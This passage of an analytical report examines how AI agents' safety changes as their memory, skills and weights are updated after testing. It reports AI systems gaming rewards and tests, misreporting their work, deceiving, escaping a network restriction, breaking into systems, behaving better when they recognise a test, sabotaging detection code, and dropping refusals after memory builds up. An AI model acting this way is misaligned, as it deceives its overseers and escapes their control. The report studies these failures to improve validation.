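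Other researchers describe in-context learning as inferring which task the examples come from. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops a Bayesian account of this kind for large models, in which each example shifts the model's belief. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists this view and gradient descent as rival explanations. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), however, argues that models may do regression well from examples by using a shortcut suited to their training data, not a general procedure.

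One result avoids much of this dispute. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the effect of a context is mathematically the same as a change in weights. In the simplest case, let A(x) be the output of an attention layer for the query alone, A(C, x) its output when the context C is present, and W the first weight matrix after that layer. Then

(W + ΔW) · A(x) = W · A(C, x), where ΔW = W · [A(C, x) − A(x)] · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

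So the network with weights W and the context gives the same output as it would with weights W + ΔW and no context. The computer never calculates ΔW, and W does not change. Each query has its own ΔW, so a context is not equivalent to a single new model. Dherin and colleagues tested the theory on linear functions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), which extends the theory, leaves the analysis of models trained on language to later work.

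For validation, this equivalence may matter more than the exact mechanism. A release gate that requires tests for a change in W but not for a new context treats the two differently even when they have the same effect on the output.

### Where an agent keeps what it has learned

An agent has to save what the model learns from its context in order to keep it, and the simplest way is to write notes. OpenClaw, a platform for agents that run on the user's computer, keeps memory in plain text files. An agent setting up a test server might write down the server's address and the commands that worked, then read the file in a later session. Users can open and correct these files, but the agent writes to them directly, so nobody reviews the notes unless the user decides to look.

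When the records no longer fit in the context window, the agent needs retrieval. A program stores past conversations or attempts, searches for items that resemble the new request, and adds a few of them to the context. The stored items can also be lessons or procedures drawn from those records. *Memory Tax* (2026) describes one method that turns past attempts into step-by-step workflows and another, G-Memory, that stores general insights alongside the attempts. *ReasoningBank* (2025) extracts strategies from both successes and failures.

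Reviewing each record when the agent saves it may not be enough, because the program later selects and combines records. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One authorised email promised an employee £15,000 in severance pay, and another promised a second employee £25,000. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject either email, but the memory system summarised them as payments of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

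An agent can also save a skill, a file of instructions for one type of task, sometimes with code. It may load the file when a new task seems to need it. People write or select some skills, but the agent may also write its own, perhaps without anyone reading them. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment management, describes these self-written skills as unvalidated instructions. Saved code is easier to check than a note because someone can run it on test cases, but code that works on one task may be unsafe on the next.

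Finally, an agent can rewrite the standing instructions or the sequence of steps it follows on every task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) develops a framework for evolving contexts in this way. Such an edit changes the scaffold (s in the earlier notation) and can affect tasks unrelated to the one that prompted it. Automated versions often review edits by score. AFlow, for example, tries many workflows and uses their results on test problems to guide the search, so it checks a new workflow only for what those problems measure.

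### What agents gain from experience

A record of past attempts greatly improved the performance of the small model that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested. Skills can also help, depending on where they come from. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested three combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks. Skills curated by people raised the pass rate by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points. When the agent wrote skills for a task in one session and a fresh agent used them in the next, the pass rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills.

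*FinSkillBench* also found that self-written skills usually didn't help. It suggests this was because its agents had to work out a reusable method, write it down, reload it and solve the task within 12 turns, and nobody tested the method first. The benchmark did not examine whether such skills become useful when an agent keeps, tests and corrects them over many tasks.

*Skill∞* (2026) comes closer to an answer. It describes a system that automatically optimises skills, and compares it with other approaches on SkillsBench tasks, using the model GPT-6 Luna throughout:

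| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent itself | 42.9% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |
| Optimised by Skill∞ without its self-improvement step | 55.9% |
| Optimised by the full Skill∞ system | 60.7% |

Results varied widely by subject area, which the averages don't show. Skill∞ did better than the human-curated skills in four of the eight areas, worse in three and equally well in one. Still, the gap between the second row and the last suggests that an agent's own experience becomes much more useful when some process selects and improves what the agent saves.

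*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) gave agents good skills mixed with irrelevant ones and, in other tests, made them search a collection of 34,000 skills. The agents performed substantially worse when they had to find the right skills themselves. An agent that saves a skill after every task may therefore benefit less from each one as its collection grows.

Building the memory also costs money. In one household-task benchmark that *Memory Tax* uses, the agent gathers experience on 300 tasks before a test on 134, and the paper spreads the cost of that preparation over the test tasks. By the same accounting, a memory that recovers its cost in a busy customer-service department may waste money for someone who uses the agent twice a month.

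A rising success rate does not prove that memory caused the rise, because later tasks may be easier. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends running the same tasks with the memory kept and with it reset, using the same model, context size and amount of computation. Otherwise, a longer context or more attempts could explain the difference in results.

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) questions whether any of this counts as learning. It argues that most benchmarks test how well an agent looks up past events, and proposes removing the specific record and checking whether the skill remains. The distinction between lookup and learning matters for predicting failures, because an agent that depends on lookup may lose its advantage on a case with no similar record. It may not matter to a user who just wants invoices in the right format.

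### How behaviour gets worse

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave a coding agent based on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of practice at ordinary software repairs, and the agent summarized its attempts as strategies. The researchers then put those strategies in its context and asked it to write harmful programs. The agent refused 54.4% of these requests, down from 99.4% before the practice, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

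Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself brought refusals back up to only 66.9%. The result comes from one agent and one benchmark. Adding unrelated text of the same length to the context would help show how much of the drop in refusals came from the strategies themselves.

Security problems also arose with saved tools and workflows. Shao and colleagues tested agents built on eight models with 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool made for the first task could create a security problem in the second. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases, either because the tool was insecure or because they used it without a necessary check. This figure alone doesn't show that reuse caused the problems, since the models might also write insecure code from scratch.

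In the workflow experiment, AFlow spent 20 rounds improving how a system based on Qwen2.5-72B solved coding problems. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow, which generated three answers and picked one, looked harmless, but it tended to pick more detailed answers, which could be more dangerous when the request was harmful.

Feedback from users can also mislead an agent. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Some time after round 50, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings.

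They also wrote 40 short histories in which a bad shortcut had worked well, such as reassuring a patient instead of sending for help. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the shortcut in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none did. The researchers designed the histories to tempt the models, so the percentage is not an estimate of how often this would happen in practice.

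This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) explains that it can happen during use as well as in training, and credits Pan and colleagues with describing this "in-context reward hacking" in 2024. For example, an agent that writes a newsletter and sees how many people open each issue might make its headlines steadily more alarming. Better models still have this problem. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect tests for their code. The models could change only the code, so they should have left a correct program alone, but even the latest ones often changed it to fit the tests.

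Bad examples may also affect a model's behavior on subjects they don't cover. Training a model on a narrow set of faulty data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Afonin and colleagues reporting that narrow examples in the context can have this effect without any training. But an agent's memory usually contains a mixture of records, so a result for narrow examples may not apply to it.

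Even a reasonable request can cause an agent to misbehave later if the agent remembers it too broadly. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, and the agent later acted on high-stakes tasks without checking. On ImpossibleBench, which alters the tests in coding tasks to see whether a model will cheat, stronger models from Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus families cheated more when they had memory. The experiments mostly tested one family of models and used fairly short scenarios designed to reveal harm.

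Outdated information can also mislead an agent. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) gave small models an outdated note and a reliable tool that contradicted it. In the basic test, models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights never followed the note. In a harder version, the largest model followed it every time, and its accuracy fell from 100% to zero.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues made the most careful measurement of how risk changes as ordinary memories build up. They first ran an email agent on a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, covering the period when the firm was approaching collapse. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had a memory, because the emails became more sensitive. To separate the effect of memory from the effect of the emails, they replayed part of a message history, saved a copy of the resulting memory, and ran the same 40 requests on it without letting the agent add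 to it. They repeated this every 200 messages, and counted a violation only if the agent behaved safely on the same request without memory.

In simulated medical and university offices, memory systems that searched widely through old records eventually caused violations on roughly 30% to 50% of requests. For a system that kept only recent records, the rate mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. These requests had already caused trouble in a pilot, so the figures overstate the rate in ordinary use, but randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend. Most of the increase remained when the messages were shuffled, which suggests that the content of the memory mattered more than its order.

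They then tested four models on OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, with up to 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) of harmless developer notes in memory. Agents exposed passwords more often as the notes grew longer, and never flagged the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase. GPT-5.4's failure rate reached 10% on OpenClaw (two of 20 requests) and 30% on SecLaw (six of 20), but these counts are too small to compare the platforms with much confidence.

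But more experience doesn't always make an agent less safe. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed 400 threats at eight points in a conversation and found that agents handled them better after some routine tasks than at the start. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) mainly studies hostile text that enters an agent's memory. This text reduced the agents' safety score to about a fifth of its original value within five sessions. In the comparison group, where agents accumulated only harmless memories, the score rose by about 14%.

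Routine work may help an agent recognise an obviously harmful request but make it less attentive to risks inside the routine, such as a password in a log file. This would reconcile the cold-start result with that of Al-Tawaha and colleagues. It wouldn't explain why Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused fewer openly harmful requests after practice. The evidence supports the claim that memory can greatly change an agent's safety, but not that the change is always in the same direction.

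### What tests of the frozen weights can establish

A test of a new agent supports a claim about V(θ₀, m₀, s₀; D₀), where the memory m₀ is usually empty. It can show which tasks the model can do without help, and whether it refuses harmful requests when nothing in its memory encourages it to comply. Developers can use the test to reject a model that is unsafe from the start. After three months, the weights θ₀ may be unchanged, but the agent has a different memory and perhaps different instructions. The Qwen agent would have passed a refusal test at first, with a score of 99.4%, but it later refused barely half the requests with the same weights.

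Memories are inputs, so testers can sample them as they sample other inputs. Al-Tawaha and colleagues did this by testing the same requests on saved copies of a growing memory. The enormous number of possible memories doesn't rule out sampling, since opinion polls also work without asking everyone. The sample's usefulness depends on whether it resembles the memories that agents will have and how many independent memories it includes.

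Forty requests run on the same memory test only that one memory. If a tester grows 300 independent memories and finds no failures, then by the rule of three the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of such memories lead to failure on the test. In a service with 100,000 users, that could still be 1,000 agents.

The length of each history also matters. Suppose one interaction in 500 can teach an agent a harmful rule, as the refund did. An agent that handles 20 interactions a day for 90 days has a 97% chance of meeting at least one such interaction (1 − 0.998¹⁸⁰⁰), while a simulated history of 50 interactions has only about a 10% chance of including one. Twenty of these short histories together have an 86% chance, so a tester can find this kind of fault by running many of them. But the tester needs long histories to find a fault that appears only after thousands of records have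 accumulated.

Before release, testers don't have the memory a new agent will build up over three months of use. They can simulate one or replay old messages, but recorded messages don't react to the agent's replies. In real use, a customer who receives an undeserved refund may come back for another and tell friends. Backtests in trading have the same weakness, because recorded prices don't react to the model's trades.

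Once the agent is in use, the operator can copy its memory and test the copy. The operator then doesn't have to guess what the memory will contain, but the result applies only to the memory at the time of the copy. In the customer-service simulation, the test at round 50 showed no problem, but by the test at round 60 the agent had already learned to give refunds too freely. A shop can recover from a few bad refunds between tests, but an agent with permission to delete customer records could do irreversible damage in that time.

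## How the weights of general agents are updated

Developers usually train each new version of a model away from live use, and in 2026 they have often released one within weeks of the last. When a developer replaces an agent's model, an operator who has tested the agent's memory has to test it again, because the new version may respond differently to the same notes.

### Snapshots, aliases and release dates

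Software requests a language model by name. Some names refer to a snapshot, a saved set of weights that stays the same while the developer offers it. Others are aliases, which the developer can redirect to a newer snapshot. In June 2023, OpenAI redirected the alias "gpt-4" from its March snapshot to its June one. A program that used the alias could start behaving differently even though its owner had changed nothing, while a program that requested the March snapshot by its own name kept the old weights.

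Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared those two snapshots in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked each whether 500 numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that the model had become less capable.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. The March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so neither was really checking whether a number was prime. The June version also put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as errors. The change was mostly in the model's behaviour, not its capability, but a customer's program that ran the model's code directly would still have broken.

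People who use a model through ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer app, have less control than programmers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of its launch in ChatGPT, all under the same name. The practice continued in October 2026, when OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document for an update to two models it had introduced 15 days earlier.

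New names also appear quickly. OpenAI lists its releases by date, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) adds the most recent one:

| Date in 2026 | Release | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 56 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 19 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | 27 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 22 |

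The average interval is 26 days, but these models differ in price and purpose, so no customer needs all of them. Someone who always used the newest Sol model would have switched after 7 days and again after 49. The flagship, Astra, went 75 days without a successor. Other developers release models about as often. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the companies' own announcements, Anthropic released its new top model on 9 November and Google released three models between 10 and 18 November.

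Customers can keep using a model for some time after a newer one is released. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic will not retire its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, before 9 November 2027. A bank that needs eight weeks to validate a model could skip several releases and use one tested version for ten months. It would miss any improvements in later versions, including safety fixes, and would have to switch when its version was retired, even if it had not finished validating a replacement.

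### What a new version has to pass

OpenAI explained in 2025 how it made and tested updates to GPT-4o. It started with a model trained on a large body of text and trained it further on examples of good answers. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model answered prompts and several reward signals scored the answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. Developers tested many small changes to this process separately, then combined them into one candidate update.

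Automated tests then measured the candidate's skills in areas such as mathematics and coding. Staff who knew the intended behaviour well spent time talking to it. Safety tests could block a release, though they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, a small share of users received the new model in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

By September 2026 the published tests covered much more of what agents do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings, deceives users about its coding work, or responds to messages from outside agents. It also covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. OpenAI simulated deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, to forecast misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company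 that tests AI systems for deception, carried out external evaluations.

A model that passes these tests may still be released in stages or only to some users. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* describes a release that began with selected enterprise customers and reached ordinary subscribers over the following days. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, only to verified organisations. Such a release decision covers the safeguards and the users as well as the weights, so removing a safeguard would require a new decision even if the weights stayed the same.

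Similarly, a threshold in a developer's safety policy may determine which controls a model needs rather than whether customers get it. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level for the most dangerous capabilities, and released it with stronger safeguards.

A release gate also cannot prevent harm during training, when a model that learns by using real tools can already affect the outside world. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra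 AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

### The GPT-4o update that passed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The automated tests had generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response. The company had not asked the testers to look for sycophancy and had no release test that measured it.

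OpenAI initially said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined badly. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how two harmless changes can do this. Let an answer's total reward be P + wU, where P is the main reward, U the reward from user ratings, and w the relative weight of those ratings. A frank answer earns P = 1.0 and U = 0.2, and a flattering one earns P = 0.7 and U = 0.8. The frank answer wins if

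1.0 + 0.2w > 0.7 + 0.8w

which holds as long as w is below 0.5. Suppose w starts at 0.1 and two changes each add 0.3. Either change alone gives 0.4, and the model stays frank. Both together give 0.7, and training now favours flattery. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would have approved both.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause it. If OpenAI had checked the ratings against a measure not used in training, such as whether the model corrected a user's factual mistake, it might have found a discrepancy before release.

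On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The fastest fix was a change to the scaffold, while the full fix depended on still having the old weights ready to run. Neither could undo advice that people had already followed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

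OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's general behaviour block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative. Until then, it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress, and they had rarely blocked a release directly.

### The GPT-6.1 model that failed

In September 2026, deception helped to block the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai,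 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Jain described a trade-off. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Suppose an agent has to repair a sales report but lacks access to the database. A lazy agent stops there, while a persistent one may look for another way in and use a password it finds in a colleague's file. Training that rewards only the finished report favours the persistent agent, and a separate test is needed to detect how it gained access.

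OpenAI had built such a test for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The test measures whether a model oversteps its limits when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public service, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Yet the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation, tampering with software that others depend on.

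OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical reading of the system card, relays OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is similar to one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 from release. The press reports on GPT-6.1 give no scores, so they don't show how far it fell short or how much better GPT-6.2 is. OpenAI seems to judge the model as a whole when deciding whether to release it, and outsiders can't check how consistently it does so.

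GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. Mowshowitz argues that this makes tests more misleading over time, so an unchanged score may hide a decline. A small calculation supports him. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and behaves well in all of those, while in the rest it misbehaves at its true rate p. The measured rate is then

(1 − r) · p

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves 10% of the time in real use, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. A successor that recognises 90% of tests and misbehaves 20% of the time in real use has the same measured rate. The assumption is extreme, but even a weaker tendency to behave well in recognised tests would bias the comparison in the same direction.

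Still, the 2026 gate stopped a model for a kind of behaviour that the 2025 gate had mostly only tracked. This is an improvement at one company, and that company is the main source for both accounts.

### When an update needs a new assessment

A full round of tests every few weeks is expensive, so developers need a rule for when an older assessment still applies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, covered new frontier models and any incremental update that raised a model's capabilities by an unexpectedly significant amount. An earlier version of Anthropic's equivalent policy, from October 2024, called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The second condition covers the buildup of small changes, which ESMA later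 warned about in trading.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks agree to update their reports to regulators when they have reasonable grounds to think the earlier safety justification no longer holds, for example after further training or after the model gains new tools. They also agree to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The European Commission's guidelines treat later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a new version doesn't automatically count as a new model.

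The GPT-4o update would probably not have triggered rules based on capability, because the danger came from what the model tended to say rather than from any new ability. The EU code is broader because it also covers a model's propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. But someone must first notice that a propensity has changed, and in April 2025 no release test checked for the change.

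Developers can also reuse part of an earlier assessment. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, with separate sections on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), prompt injection, hallucinations and alignment. This is a sensible compromise if the old evidence covers what the two models share, but it is hard to say what two neural networks share, as the earlier discussion of retraining explained.

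### Training on live use at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, updates its models far more often. Its Tab model predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains Tab on which suggestions users accept.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

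0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Training adjusts the weights with a policy gradient. In the notation used earlier, with R for the reward,

∇J(θ) = E[ R · ∇ log π(a | x; θ) ]

where J is the expected reward and E an average over the model's actions. The formula makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. But the average must come from actions that the *current* weights produced. After each update, the old data no longer fit the formula exactly, and Cursor has to put the new version in front of users to collect more. The frequent releases are therefore part of the training method, and each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

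The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted rose by 28%. If that is a relative increase and the number of opportunities to make suggestions stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests on the updated model and deploys it if there is no significant regression. In an A/B test, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell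 by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

These gains are modest, and they were measured by Cursor, which sells the product. Cursor also reports that it originally discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

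Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. This fault was harder to recognise because asking is often the right thing to do. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch, because real users complain when the work isn't done. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must produce a better model. The argument is strongest for faults that users notice quickly, such as code that doesn't run, and weaker for faults like security holes, which may go unnoticed for months. A reward can also capture what people like in the moment and still train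 a worse model, as happened when GPT-4o's users rewarded flattery.

With a release every five hours, Cursor could produce about 34 versions a week, so the test for each has to be short. If a model passes 60% of the tasks in a 500-task test, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about 3 percentage points. A version half a point worse than the previous one would almost certainly pass, and 34 such losses in a week would make the model 17 points worse. As with recalibrated trading algorithms, a comparison with a much older version would reveal the total loss. Cursor's large number of users also helps it detect small changes in live use.

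By this report's definitions, Composer is very frequent retraining with a short release gate, not online learning, because Cursor tests each version before deploying it. OpenAI also describes testing its updates between training and release. Tab may be closer to online learning, because the account of it describes deploying a version and collecting data for the next without mentioning a separate test in between. For both Composer and Tab, all users share the same model, and no individual user's agent rewrites its own weights during a job.

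Cursor is considering versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. A company with unusual coding rules would benefit, but each specialised version would have fewer users to find its faults. If Cursor had 200 specialised versions and updated each one every five hours, it would have to test nearly 1,000 updates a day.

### Research on weights that keep learning

Researchers are trying to let a model absorb new information into its weights without a full training run. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) proposes a method called SEAL, in which the model reads a new passage and writes its own training material about it, such as a list of the passage's implications. A short training run on that material then updates the model's weights. The researchers taught the model to write useful material by testing many attempts and rewarding those that improved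 the updated model's answers to questions about the passage.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to answer questions about a passage from its weights, without the passage in its prompt. It scored 32.7% before any update and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding material the model wrote before SEAL training raised the score to 39.7%, and using material it wrote after SEAL training raised it to 47.0%. The last score was slightly higher than the one achieved with material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

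When SEAL updated the model on one passage after another, the model's answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, a form of catastrophic forgetting. The reward covered only the newest passage, so it did not directly encourage retaining knowledge from earlier ones.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues at Meta addressed forgetting more directly in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their model contains a large table of trainable memory slots and uses only a few of them for each input. To teach it a new fact, the method updates only the slots that the model uses much more for that fact than for ordinary text. After the model learned a set of new facts, its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the weights. With sparse memory updates, the score fell by 11%,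 and the model learned the new facts equally well.

An 11% drop is a large improvement but could still be serious in a product that keeps learning, especially if further updates cause further losses. Questions about general knowledge also don't show whether the model has kept its refusals or still asks before deleting a file, so a developer would have to test those separately.

### Narrow training with broad effects

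Weight updates can cause emergent misalignment as well as forgetting. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

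Insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, the trained model did not become broadly misaligned. The original model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give bad code to a trusting user. In another experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model almost never gave misaligned answers without the phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

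A version of the study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 and reported misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases for some models. Other groups found the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect occurred even in a model with half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that training an affected model on a few hundred good examples largely restored its behaviour.

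These experiments used deliberately bad data, such as 6,000 examples of hidden sabotage, that a careful developer would avoid. But reward hacking can supply bad examples without anyone intending it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real training tasks vulnerable to those cheats. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

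Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent. It could therefore have passed a release test made up mainly of conversations. The researchers had made cheating easier to learn than usual, so the 12% figure doesn't predict how a commercial model would behave. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, perhaps because cheating then no longer implied a bad character.

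Composer's deliberately broken calls were much milder than sabotage, and Cursor corrected them. Jackson and colleagues do not report whether the model's behavior also changed in areas the reward didn't cover. This would be worth testing at any company that trains on live feedback, because fixing the reward stops the original trick but may leave other habits the model learned with it.

The size of an update is a poor guide to this risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes responsible for it as a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 short examples used a tiny fraction of that but changed how the model answered questions about the future of humanity.

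## Where the comparison with trading and driving holds and where it fails

A company that adopts an AI agent gets weights that the developer may replace next month and a memory that starts to change on the first day. It might reasonably ask why agents shouldn't follow the practice of trading firms and carmakers, who test a version, fix it, and check again before an important change. The argument has three premises:

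Premise 1: An autonomous system that can do serious harm needs evidence of its safety before anyone uses it.

Premise 2: Such evidence applies only to the version tested.

Premise 3: Trading algorithms and automated vehicles are useful even though their makers fix them between versions.

Conclusion: General agents that can do serious harm should also stay fixed between versions.

The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because someone could accept all three premises and still deny that agents are enough like trading algorithms or cars. The argument needs a fourth premise, that agents share the features that make fixed versions workable in trading and driving. Most of the disagreement is about that premise, but the other three also need some revision.

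### Repairing the premises

Neither industry fully meets the first premise. No carmaker can drive 275 million miles with each version before release, and a trading firm learns how the market reacts to its algorithm only by placing real orders. Both start with partial evidence, limit the possible harm, and collect more evidence in use. The premise also makes danger a property of the system, but an agent's danger depends heavily on what it is permitted to do. An agent that drafts replies to customers can do little harm if a person reads each one before sending it. If the same agent can also issue refunds, deploying it requires much more evidence of safety, even though its weights are the same.

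The second premise is too narrow. Wang and colleagues' slot-machine network learned during every test game, yet their result still applied to later games of the same kind, because the weights, the reset before each game and the number of pulls stayed the same. Evidence applies to whatever stays the same between the test and the use, and this can include a way of learning. In the notation used earlier, a test of this kind can support the claim

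E[V(θ₀, mₜ, s₀; D₀)] ≥ c for every t up to T

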